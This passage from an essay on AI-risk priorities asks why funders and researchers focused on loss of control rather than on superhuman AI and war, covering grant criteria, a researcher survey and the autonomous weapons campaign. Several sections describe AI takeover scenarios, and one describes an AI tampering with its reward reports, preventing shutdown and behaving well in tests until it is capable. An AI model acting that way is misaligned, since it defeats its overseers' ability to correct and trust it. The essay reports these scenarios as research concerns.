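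If two teams have enmity 1 and µ is 2, both choose complete safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero, the best possible result in the model. Yet the loser's payoff is 1 − e = 0, the same as in a disaster. If the two teams were countries and the loser expected conquest, it might go to war to prevent this outcome. Armstrong and colleagues also left enmity above 1 outside the paper's scope. At that level, a team would prefer an AI disaster to a rival's success, and governments that have threatened nuclear retaliation may be close to that preference.

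The possibility of attack might also change the model's finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. A government that can't see how far its rival has progressed may assume the worst and strike, so some openness between armed states could be safer than secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations and merging competing teams into joint projects, which would help against both dangers.

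### When control comes first

The argument for putting control first is strongest when control is likely to fail. If the first superintelligence would escape its owners nine times in ten, whoever they were, their intentions would affect the outcome only one time in ten, and it would make sense to work on control before worrying about who the owners were. Progress on alignment makes ownership more important. If it cut the chance of escape to one in ten, the owners' intentions would affect the outcome nine times in ten.

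Shulman noticed this in 2008 when replying to Hanson, who expected brain emulations (software copies of human brains) to remain under their owners' control while people lived off their capital. Shulman argued that if owners could control emulations that well, a state could also use an obedient population of them to take over the world. He expected any American or Chinese president who understood the issue to nationalise a company that was about to gain a lead that made this possible.

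The argument also depends on a lead so large that nobody can resist effectively. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted this in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading-group post about Bostrom's fifth chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread because a small group with an advantage still does further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. In a comment on the post, he added that a 1,000-fold gain would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing the world's.

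Christiano expected wartime alliances to share technology until at most a handful of factions remained. In that world, no single system's goals would determine the future. Grace similarly wrote in her notes that all the copies of an AI might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity, but would not act as one power if different owners controlled them. The owners' aims and the relations between them would then matter a great deal.

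Even if progress is very fast, obedient AI systems could do lasting harm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher Will MacAskill co-wrote, treats a century of technological progress within a few years as a real possibility. It lists new weapons of mass destruction and autocracies that rely on AI among the resulting challenges, and neither requires an AI to escape human control.

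Turchin and Denkenberger gave a reason to expect the first powerful AI to obey its owners, at least initially. An AI that revolts early has to fight its creators while it is still rebuilding itself, so it would probably develop more slowly than one that has its owners' help and fewer enemies. They argued that the owners most willing to help an AI gain power over the outside world are likely to be armed forces.

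They also translated a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *Investigation*, in which a character imagines each superpower handing its military planning to a computer. The computer asks for money to make itself bigger. If parliament stops to debate the request, the other side may pull ahead, so parliament eventually loses its say. Competition gives each government a reason to hand over control even without a technical failure, which makes it hard to separate the problem of war from the problem of control.

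More recent writers disagree about the premise of a decisive advantage and what follows from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, predicted that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He concluded that it mattered who owned it, and that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian powers. He also asked whether they would avoid self-destruction on the way, but he clearly thought the lead worth having. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers, and warns that racing would increase nuclear instability and make technical safety research less effective.

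Those who put control first reply that a government gains nothing by winning a race to build something it cannot direct. Grace (2026) argued in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a competitor that cares only about itself. This is a good argument against choosing to race, but it leaves open what a government should do about a rival that races anyway, or about one that turns out to have solved the control problem.

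MIRI now discusses war openly while keeping its old order of priority. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from its technical governance team, list four core risks: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the lasting entrenchment of harmful values or regimes. They call loss of control the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon, and think it would probably mean human extinction. They then rate the risks under four possible government responses. These are their ratings for loss of control and war:

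| Government response | Loss of control | War |
|---|---|---|
| Countries build the means to stop AI development together, then halt it | Low | Low |
| The United States races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide | High | High |
| Governments leave most decisions to companies | High | Mid |
| Countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Mid | High |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, but they show how far the agenda has moved from the older argument. Barnett and Scher give war the top rating in two of the four cases, and in the sabotage case they rate it above loss of control. The halt they recommend would reduce both risks, and they argue that the means to enforce one would be useful even to people who doubt that alignment is hard.

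They also ask how an American project would turn a lead in AI capabilities into a decisive advantage over other countries, which they count among the project's difficult challenges. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had mostly expected a large enough lead in intelligence to produce that advantage. If a government also has to build weapons and get past other countries' defences, then even researchers who think control is the greater worry have to consider those countries' armed forces.

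## How did funders' criteria favour work on loss of control?

Researchers who thought control came first still needed funding, and from 2015 much of it came from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, the funder that had noticed the imbalance. The project chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its staff found it much easier to see how to spend money on the risk of losing control than on the risk of war, but in the project's main statements on AI over the next ten years, they did not conclude that loss of control was the bigger danger.

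### The three criteria in 2016

For a risk, importance is the chance of the disaster multiplied by how bad it would be. Tractability is how much of the risk a given increase in effort would remove. Neglectedness matters because the first people to study a problem usually pick up the easiest gains, so an extra million dollars goes further where few have spent anything. Roughly,

value of an extra dollar ≈ importance × tractability ÷ money already spent on the problem.

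If two problems receive the same funding, and one is twice as important but only a quarter as tractable, an extra dollar does half as much good on that problem as on the other.

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky applied the criteria to AI in an essay for GiveWell's Open Philanthropy Project. He focused mainly on "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. He divided the most serious dangers into misuse and accidents, and counted loss of control as an accident.

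The essay gives little reason to put accidents ahead of misuse on importance alone. Karnofsky thought the potential damage from misuse was "nearly limitless" and might be permanent. His rough impression was that a globally catastrophic accident was not very likely, since he expected people to take precautions, but that the risk could still matter a great deal because of the stakes. However, the misusers he had in mind were authoritarians, terrorists and other people or institutions that want power, and the essay leaves out the 2015 overview's example of nuclear deterrence.

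How neglected a problem looked depended on whose work a donor counted. Armed forces and foreign ministries spent vastly more on winning or preventing wars than anyone spent on alignment, so a donor who counted them would not have seen war as neglected. A donor who counted only people studying what a state might do with superhuman AI would have found even fewer of them than alignment researchers. Karnofsky saw gaps in both technical and policy work. He wanted leading AI researchers to work on technical safety, and institutions with policy expertise to think through how governments should react to transformative AI. He wrote that he was particularly interested in ways to reduce future misuse.

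His biggest reservation about the cause had long been its tractability, because work on a technology that might be a century away could easily be futile. By 2016 he had changed his mind, largely because AI researchers had shown him technical problems that people could start on immediately. He gave the example of a program that learns to play Atari games by choosing moves that raise the score. A much more capable system with access to the outside world might discover that it could raise its score by tampering with whatever reports it, and by stopping anyone from switching the system off. It might behave well in every test until it was capable enough to find this strategy. The challenge is to design a learning system that pursues the real goal instead of the reported score.

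A doctoral student can work on a small version of that problem with ordinary software and publish the result. For misuse, Karnofsky had only a preliminary feeling that there was useful work to do, and the funder had just begun discussing which kinds of misuse to worry about.

He also thought policy work could backfire. He believed regulating AI in 2016 would probably do harm, by slowing useful systems or driving research underground or abroad. People the funder paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible, which might lead to premature regulation. In 2015 GiveWell had guessed that technical research, by contrast, was particularly unlikely to lead to more regulation, and might even reduce the demand for it by showing that computer scientists were taking the risks seriously.

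Karnofsky also argued that technical work would indirectly help with misuse. If researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents, people could turn their attention to misuse. If accidents proved hard to prevent, the technical work would be extremely valuable in itself. In both cases the technical work comes first. That order is sensible if work on misuse can wait, but the funder's own example from 2015 suggests that the military problem may need attention sooner.

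The funder's choice of advisers probably also favoured work on loss of control. Karnofsky reported that the funder had asked 35 AI researchers to discuss its plans and had spoken with 25, about three-quarters of them academics or senior people at private laboratories. Such researchers can judge whether a machine learning problem is solvable, but few could judge whether a study of crisis diplomacy would be useful. Karnofsky did worry about an "echo chamber" formed by his closest technical advisers and by effective altruists, who use evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good.

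### Paying people who were already there

FLI's 2015 grant programme had already favoured researchers in established technical fields. The call for proposals, as GiveWell summarised it, listed four problems in computer science: proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification is right, keeping intruders out, and keeping people in control of a running system. It also covered law, ethics, economics and education, and invited proposals for policy centres. Applicants could study whether to ban some autonomous weapons or whether some systems must stay under meaningful human control. The call did not list military strategy or deterrence as topics.

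About 300 teams applied, asking for nearly $100 million in total. According to Open Philanthropy, Amodei helped review the first round, so he saw what researchers were proposing. He was an adviser who thought automated military strategy might be badly understudied, but an expert panel made the final decisions. FLI kept rejected proposals confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it turned down any proposals to study superhuman AI and war.

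The funder wanted variety, because nobody could know which research would turn out to matter. But apart from general forecasting, the directions it tentatively considered most promising were technical, such as making AI systems more transparent, less fragile when circumstances change, and better at judging their own uncertainty. The funder also valued the programme as the first open competition to pay for mainstream academic work on AI safety. Seeking mainstream academic work favoured subjects in which academics had laboratories and students.

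Daniel Dewey, the funder's programme officer for AI, gave a talk to effective altruists called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). He separated misalignment risks, which include loss of control, from strategic risks, which come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. His examples of strategic risks included arms races, pre-emptive conflict and a government using a strong lead against most people's interests.

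He began with strategic risks because effective altruists had historically emphasised them less. He said the funder was "not really sure how to build this field". The work needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic discipline seemed to contain them. The funder's grants so far were scattered and experimental.

The people needed for alignment research, by contrast, were already in computer science departments. The funder had made large grants to Stuart Russell and colleagues in Berkeley and to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in Montreal, and it was planning a fellowship for doctoral students. Dewey explained that a new research field needs professors who can supervise students, students who want the topics, and workshops where they can meet, all of which philanthropists knew how to fund. He also hoped to track how each field grew,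 since nobody can run experiments on the long-term future of civilisation to see which grants helped. Growth is easier to measure when a field has a name, conferences and doctoral programmes.

Dewey treated the lack of a field as a reason to experiment, and strategic research did get money. But some of that money went towards loss of control, because his list of strategic risks included racing developers spending too little on safety.

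### The $55 million exception

In its largest early effort to address the staffing problem, the funder recommended $55 million over five years in January 2019 to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. Jason Matheny, the former head of the American intelligence community's research agency, led the center, and its first staff included people from the CIA and the Pentagon. The grant was about eight times the total of FLI's 2015 awards.

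Open Philanthropy's reasons were similar to the worry it had recorded in 2015. It thought American security officials often confused technological superiority with safety. It also thought that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could greatly worsen accidents and "emergent effects" such as arms races and first strikes by governments that feared losing their weapons if they waited. It still worried about drawing premature regulatory attention to AI, but expected CSET to be careful.

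Good Ventures, the foundation behind the funder, lists a further $8 million for CSET in *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* (2021). Later that year CSET announced another $42 million, which brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million. By then it had over 50 full-time staff and had published more than 120 reports.

So this funder did support work on security policy. But CSET's goals were to follow developments in important technologies, especially in countries of interest to American officials, to brief those officials on practical options, and to train people for government jobs. A think tank with these goals will mostly study AI that already exists or soon will. That work may be valuable and still leave out what a government would do with an AI that plans better than its entire general staff.

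*Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), by Open Philanthropy's director for AI governance, Luke Muehlhauser, lists 37 of the funder's grants in this area. He estimated that 22 of them went almost entirely to governance, meaning the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Nine of the 22 went to organisations that specialise in security. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, received four, and the others went to CSET, RAND, Stanford's security centre, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the consultancy WestExec. Open Philanthropy made seven of the nine grants in 2019 or 2020, several years after it began supporting alignment research. The list names the recipients but not the topics, so it can't show how many of these grants paid for work on superhuman AI.

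Muehlhauser also explained why governance work tended to score badly even when the subject was important. A donor often can't tell whether reaching a goal would help or hurt, which he called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in America and Europe, for instance, might make AI safer, or might hand the lead to countries with lower standards. He illustrated the cost with a $1 million grant:

- With a 40 per cent chance of doing 100 units of good and a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing, the grant is worth 40 units on average, or one unit for every $25,000.
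- With the same chance of success, a 40 per cent chance of doing nothing and a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, it is worth 20 units, or one for every $50,000.

In the second case the grant is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but it is only half as cost-effective. Muehlhauser had encountered this problem more often with governance grants than with grants for technical alignment work. The problem is likely to be severe for research on military uses of superhuman AI. A study showing that AI could expose a country's nuclear forces might persuade governments to negotiate, or persuade one of them to build such a system.

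Muehlhauser did give an example of AI leading to nuclear war, in which the United States and Russia had automated key parts of nuclear command with quite limited AI, and this caused a large war nobody intended. In a footnote he added that the funder might not focus on cases like this if philanthropy could do little about them, or if even a larger nuclear war was unlikely to have much longtermist significance. Longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future, so they consider a disaster far less important if humanity recovers from it. These were the two main reasons for giving war a low priority, one about tractability and the other about importance. Muehlhauser raised both conditionally and did not say that he believed either.

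### The question from 2015

GiveWell had left open how the risks of misuse and loss of control compare in size, and the funder's later statements contain no estimate. In 2017, an audience member suggested to Dewey that strategic problems might be the biggest risk, given how much the winner of a race could gain. Dewey replied that the field needed full-time experts so that nobody would have to invent a strategy in a last-minute panic, but he did not say which risk was larger.

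Karnofsky came closest to comparing the two risks by funders' criteria in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, a post on his personal blog, Cold Takes. He ranked possible transitions to a world dominated by new kinds of minds from worst to best. Misaligned AI was the worst, followed by "Adversarial Technological Maturity", in which rivals are still competing when they reach very advanced technology. The ranking covers only part of one criterion, because it is based on how bad the outcomes would be and leaves out how likely they are and how much a donor could do about them.

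In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, who ran the funder by 2025, named three dangers that particularly concerned them: extreme misuse, loss of control, and changes in military and information systems so fast that a crisis might escalate by accident. They did not rank the three. They then said they focused on the highest-stakes risks, and gave catastrophic misuse and loss of control as examples, but not accidental escalation.

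The funder may not have needed to know whether some other risk was larger. If alignment research was good value and the funder had money to spare, it could fund that research without making the comparison. The comparison matters more when staff time spent on one risk leaves less for the other, and Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that senior staff time was scarcer than money.

### A billion dollars in 2026

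The sums have since grown much larger. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 (Coefficient Giving, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. The 2025 figure was about a third of its giving to all causes that year, which totalled just over $1 billion (Berger, *2025 Letter from the CEO*, 2026).

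Coefficient Giving did not divide these amounts by type of risk, but the grants it chose to describe are mostly for technical work, and none is for research on military use. The largest was $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is bigger than all of CSET's funding from 2019 to 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, was to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, got $68 million over three years.

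Security policy still received some money. Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, gave RAND $6 million to spend at its president's discretion. The president, Matheny, who had moved there after leaving CSET, assigned the money to RAND's centre for technology and security policy.

One funder dominates the field, so its judgement is unusually influential. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of donors based partly on guesses, estimates that this funder provided about $400 million in 2025, nearly three-quarters of the giving listed for that year. The next largest donor was Longview Philanthropy, with $60 million.

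Calls for proposals are another sign of what funders wanted, because applicants shape their plans to fit them. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call for technical safety research was about the danger that AI systems might pursue goals their makers did not intend. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, had six subject areas: technical governance tools, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. A study of superhuman AI and deterrence could have fitted under international governance or strategic analysis, but no area was specifically military.

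Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* came closer to military uses of AI. It addressed the danger that a small group might use AI to gain lasting power over everyone else, and focused largely on AI that obeys one person or faction, sometimes secretly. Its twelve priority areas included oversight of AI in national security and chains of command for autonomous weapons. On weapons, though, Longview was more interested in who might seize control of future systems than in current problems such as crisis escalation. Researchers could now get money to study how an obedient military AI might help someone take over a country or the world, but research on how fear and mistakes might lead two governments into war remained marginal to what Longview wanted to fund.

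### What researchers thought in August 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety or governance, either independently or at organisations including MIRI, FHI, FLI, CSET and Open Philanthropy. They asked how likely the different dangers were and received 75 replies.

Respondents had to imagine that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of several explanations was. In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Paul Christiano had described the next two scenarios. In one, many AI systems learn to seek influence and eventually take it from humans. In the other, many systems pursue goals that are easy to measure until people lose some of their control over the future. The fourth scenario was a war between humans that would not have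 been catastrophic without advances in AI, and the fifth was deliberate misuse of AI outside such a war. Respondents could also choose "other scenarios".

The median for each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, so the typical respondent thought war about as likely an explanation as Superintelligence. "Other scenarios" had the highest median, 20 per cent. Clarke and his colleagues wrote that Superintelligence had nevertheless "received far more scrutiny than the others". Sixty-nine per cent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for Superintelligence since entering the field.

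A funder could still defend spending more on loss of control, because three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI. When Clarke and his colleagues added up each respondent's figures for those three, the median total was 50 per cent.

Comparing 50 per cent with about 11 for war somewhat overstates the gap, because the median of a total can differ from the sum of the medians. Three medians of at most 12.5 per cent sum to no more than 37.5, but the median of the totals was 50. A few high answers can raise an average without moving the median, and the average for every scenario was between 15 and 25 per cent. Using war's average of at least 15 instead of its median lowers the ratio from about 4.5 to 1 to about 3.3 to 1.

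The respondents were very unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (an answer picked at random) to 6 (complete certainty). For each scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. Clarke and his colleagues published only a shortened version of the results and warned readers to treat them cautiously, partly because of flaws in the survey's design. They had also asked people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the estimates for war came from people who had already thought it worth an hour of their time.

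The war scenario also differs from military use of superhuman AI. It includes wars made worse by ordinary AI, but leaves out a government using an obedient superintelligence to take over the world with little fighting, which would count as misuse. The survey didn't cover a war that killed a billion people without permanently ruining humanity's prospects.

### Dividing 100 researchers

The following example uses the survey's numbers to illustrate what the three criteria would favour. No funder is known to have used it.

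Suppose that putting x researchers on a risk does an amount of good equal to p × t × ln x, where p is the probability of the disaster and t is its tractability. The logarithm means that every doubling of effort buys the same amount of safety. One more researcher then adds about pt/x. If this is higher for loss of control than for war, a funder can gain by moving someone across, so the best split is the one that makes the two equal:

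researchers on control ÷ researchers on war = (p × t for control) ÷ (p × t for war)

With probabilities of 50 and 11 per cent and equal tractability, the ratio is about 4.5 to 1. If war is only a third as tractable, the ratio is about 14 to 1. The table includes a more generous case that counts misuse along with war by adding the two medians. Adding medians is only roughly valid.

| Assumption about the danger from people | Control to war | War's share of 100 researchers | Outsiders on war who would bring that share to zero |
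|---|---|---|---|
| War only, 11%, equally tractable | 4.5 to 1 | 18 | 22 |
| War only, 11%, a third as tractable | 14 to 1 | 7 | 7 |
| War and misuse, 22%, equally tractable | 2.3 to 1 | 31 | 44 |

The last column accounts for neglectedness, assuming that no outsiders work on control. In the top row, if 22 outsiders already work on war, the funder can put all 100 of its own researchers on control and the overall ratio will still be 4.5 to 1.

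On these assumptions, the criteria justify a very lopsided split, but they justify ignoring war only if outsiders are already studying it. A very small field is a partial exception. MIRI and FHI had about thirteen researchers between them in 2014 and 2015. At 14 to 1, just under one of them should have been studying war. Nobody can draw firm conclusions from one missing person, but in a field of a thousand, 68 would be missing.

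This result depends on the assumption that good done grows with the logarithm of effort. If it grows with the square root instead, the best ratio is the square of the one above, so 4.5 to 1 becomes about 21 to 1 and 14 to 1 becomes about 186 to 1. At 186 to 1, a field of 100 would have about half a person on war, so near-total neglect would be correct. Square-root returns are less plausible for a subject that has barely begun, because the first few papers can define the problem and rule out obvious mistakes, which leaves less easy work for later papers. Dewey's experience also suggests that a field may produce almost nothing until it has supervisors, students and meetings. In that case, a lone researcher on war may achieve very little, and a funder would have to choose between building a proper group and leaving the subject alone.

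It is hard to tell whether outsiders were doing the work. Many scholars studied war, and many studied the AI that armed forces already had. Suppose there were 200 of them and a twentieth of their work would still apply to superhuman AI. They would then count as ten researchers in the table, which is enough to excuse a funder in the middle row but not in the other two. A funder that relied on this excuse would have needed to estimate how much existing defence research would apply to superhuman AI, and none of the statements described here includes such an estimate.

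At the same ratios, work on war would get about $180 million of a $1 billion budget if it is as tractable as work on loss of control, and $68 million if it is a third as tractable. CSET got more than $100 million over roughly six years, or about $17 million a year for all its work. Coefficient Giving's total for 2026 may leave out some policy grants, so its spending on work related to war could be higher than the grants it described suggest. But alignment research has also drawn more money since 2015 than almost any other part of the field, so by the funder's own criterion of neglectedness, each new dollar there now buys less than it did.

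## Why did the campaign against autonomous weapons not fill the gap?

People worried about existential risk did give sustained attention to one military use of AI, autonomous weapons. From 2015 the Future of Life Institute campaigned against them with open letters and a film that millions of people watched, and it pressed governments to agree on a ban. But these weapons need only narrow AI, and people arguing about them rarely discussed a government whose AI could plan a whole war.

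### Letters, a film and a missed deadline

In its 2015 letter, FLI called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control. In August 2017, Elon Musk and more than 100 specialists asked the United Nations for a ban. Later that year, FLI released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional film about a drone weighing around 100 grams that can recognise a particular person, attach to their head and explode. Terrorists in the film then attack a university campus with drones.

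The defence scholar Paul Scharre told readers not to fear slaughterbots. In a rebuttal summarised in Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, FLI's Max Tegmark and three co-authors argued that states may want large drone armies, that small drones are hard to stop, and that terrorists could get hold of many of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) has collected 5,218 signatures. Early signatories included Musk and the co-founders of the AI company DeepMind (Fortune, 2018). The signatories agreed that a machine should never decide whether to kill someone. The full text, reprinted in the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018), also gives a "powerful pragmatic argument" that the weapons would destabilise every country. So the campaign was never only about ethics, though ethics often came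 first. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge, Toby Walsh, an AI professor who helped organise it, said that machines "do not have the ethics" to decide who lives and who dies.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. Talks began in 2014 and became formal after a conference in December 2016. By July 2018, 26 countries supported some kind of ban. By November 2026, 98 supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, according to a count by the coalition Stop Killer Robots cited in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late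 October 2026.

These majorities were not enough, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiations on binding rules. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons.

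*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of the advocacy group Lex International, describes the last night of the conference. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write a text, and countries will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding.

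In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for a ban by 2026. They repeated the appeal in August 2026, warning of a "moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). After the Geneva talks, the ICRC (2026) regretted that there was still no clear mandate to negotiate. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the result a "significant achievement", although she accepted that others might view it less favourably.

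### An artilleryman's objections

In *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons* (2017), a post on a forum for effective altruists, Kyle Bogosian argued that its readers should not work for a ban on autonomous weapons. He had served in a field artillery unit and found the moral argument for a ban unrealistic. Before a gun crew shells a position, an officer requests the fire, and a fire direction centre checks the coordinates to avoid hitting civilians or friendly troops. The crew then fires at the angle it receives. Nobody in this chain deliberates about whether the killing is moral. If innocent people die, the blame often falls on a commander whose procedures were bad, and Bogosian thought it could fall on an engineer in the same way.

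Critics also worried that governments would go to war more often if they risked machines instead of soldiers. Bogosian accepted that this might happen but doubted that it would mean more deaths. If half of those killed in war are civilians, as he assumed, replacing every soldier with a machine would halve the deaths in each war, and the number of wars would have to more than double before the total rose.

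Bogosian had modelled the decision to go to war in a student paper. In his model, robots increased total casualties only if governments treated the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total losses from war. He thought this condition might or might not hold. He also pointed out that remotely controlled vehicles protect soldiers just as well, so a ban on autonomy would not remove the temptation to go to war.

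On escalation, he conceded that machines react faster than people, but he suggested that a clash between robots might be easier to settle, because a government can accept compensation for a wrecked machine but not for a dead soldier. He did not think a ban would slow the race towards general AI, because universities and companies were ahead of every military. He also doubted that arms control works for weapons a country really needs. He saw an advantage in military development, since armed forces would have to test lethal machines to strict standards that other users of AI might adopt.

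Much of this depends on Bogosian's assumption that a military would replace human decision-makers only once the machines were competent, and would then make no more mistakes than before. A commenter objected that a country racing a rival might neglect this kind of safety. Bogosian's claim that governments would ignore a treaty to get a vital weapon gives the objection some support, because such a government may also use the weapon before it has finished testing it.

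### Rehearsing for general AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of FLI, replied to the sceptics in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* (2020). He had a strong impression that parts of effective altruism thought the issue unimportant, but he had not seen the argument for this view "in any detail or in writing". Bogosian had posted such an argument on the same forum three years earlier, though it was mostly about whether the weapons do harm and less about whether other risks matter more.

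Aguirre's main argument for this audience was that governing autonomous weapons would be practice for governing artificial general intelligence. Both encourage races and secrecy, draw in governments, and could leave people unable to predict or stop a system. He added that early versions of each are dangerous because they are incompetent and later versions because they are competent. International bodies that work on AI, such as the OECD, usually leave out military questions to make agreement easier, so they get no practice with the conflicts of national interest that would dominate a race to general AI. Negotiating over autonomous weapons would provide some, and Aguirre thought it offered the easiest possible "win". Most AI researchers opposed an arms race in these weapons, the public disliked them, and no strong lobby was pushing for them.

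Commenters were not convinced that there was a good law to campaign for. One said that requiring a human decision might change very little, because a bored operator could press "confirm" every time without understanding the factors the system was using. The same commenter found it hard to say where autonomy begins, and thought FLI should have had a workable proposal before campaigning. A failed or useless treaty might also use up goodwill that governments would need later for general AI. A company could easily build general AI for commercial or scientific purposes, which a weapons treaty would not cover. Another commenter said that FLI assumed good legislation existed, but that most legislation does harm and the burden of proof should be on whoever proposes more.

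Aguirre answered that difficulty is not a reason to give up, and that experts had come up with plenty of good ideas once FLI brought them together. Armed forces will have some policy on these weapons whatever campaigners do, so the choice is between policies. He thought the fair comparison was with arms control agreements such as the ban on biological weapons, not with domestic regulation of business. He saw no sign that one agreement uses up the goodwill needed for another, and expected each to make the next easier. If he had to choose, he would take a treaty on powerful AI over one on weapons. He also agreed that a weapons treaty would matter less as a rehearsal if private companies built general AI with little military involvement.

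These answers explain why someone might look for a good treaty, but the commenters had asked for an example of one. The result in Geneva six years later is also evidence against an easy win. Supporters can reasonably blame the consensus rule. Countries that wanted to ban landmines gave up on the same convention in 1996 and signed their own treaty a year later, and opponents of autonomous weapons could do the same. But the United States and Russia never joined the landmine treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might save many lives, but it would give the strongest military powers no practice in restraining each other, and that practice was largely why Aguirre wanted the rehearsal.

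### Could drones kill a million people?

Aguirre's other two arguments concerned the damage these weapons could do. He defined a weapon of mass destruction as one that lets a single person kill many people without an army. He estimated that small killer drones might cost $100 each in mass production. Assuming half fail, each death would take two drones, or $200, which he doubled to $400 to cover delivery. An attack that killed 100,000 people would then cost $40 million.

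Maas and colleagues tested this claim in 2023. They counted an event as a global catastrophe if it killed at least a million people in several regions of the world within a few years. Extending Aguirre's assumptions to larger attacks gives the following numbers:

| Deaths | Drones | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (Aguirre's example) | 200,000 | $40 million |
| 1 million (Maas and colleagues' threshold) | 2 million | $400 million |
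| 8 billion (roughly everyone alive) | 16 billion | $3.2 trillion |

Many governments could afford the middle row, but Maas and colleagues doubted they would, because governments have cheaper ways to kill that many people. They put the price of an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads at $48.5 million. Aguirre estimated that a 100-kiloton strike on San Francisco would kill 200,000 people. If each warhead killed that many, the missile would cost about $80 per death, a fifth of Aguirre's figure for drones. This comparison leaves out the enormous cost of developing nuclear weapons. Drones also do not need materials as tightly controlled as uranium and plutonium. Maas and colleagues concluded that swarms looked less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

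Maas and colleagues put more weight on production. According to a 2019 forecast, the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, a thousandth of the number in the middle row. The war in Ukraine has since made that forecast useless. Factories now make small attack drones by the million, although people steer most of them. The civilian market was already much larger in 2020, when people bought about five million consumer drones, and Maas and colleagues accepted that a catastrophe might become possible if all that capacity went into weapons. Their other objections have held up better. An attacker would have to deliver the drones to several regions at once, and the smallest ones may not carry enough power or explosive to do more than spy.

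Turchin set a much higher bar and asked what it would take for drones to kill everyone. He assumed a population of ten billion and one drone per person. At $30 each, the price of a cheap camera drone in 2018, the drones would cost $300 billion. He doubted that any superpower would pay more than $100 billion for such a weapon, so the price would have to fall to $10 or less. Mass production might bring it down to about $1.30. He listed further conditions:

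- The drones must be able to travel more than 1,000 km, perhaps with help from larger carriers, when small battery-powered ones managed one or two.
- Defences must lag behind, so that swarms can find and get through the gaps.
- Armed forces must want swarms as a strategic weapon against civilians, which is most likely during an arms race or a world war.
- Superintelligence must arrive at least several years after drones small and clever enough to hunt people.

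Turchin put the chance of extinction from drones at about 1 per cent, but did not say over what period. He thought drones were much more likely to add to the destruction in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

His last condition matters most for research on superhuman AI. Drones become a danger to the whole species only if superhuman AI arrives late. Someone who expects superintelligence soon can therefore dismiss slaughterbots as an existential risk and still have good reason to worry about what armed forces will do with superintelligence.

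### The route through nuclear war

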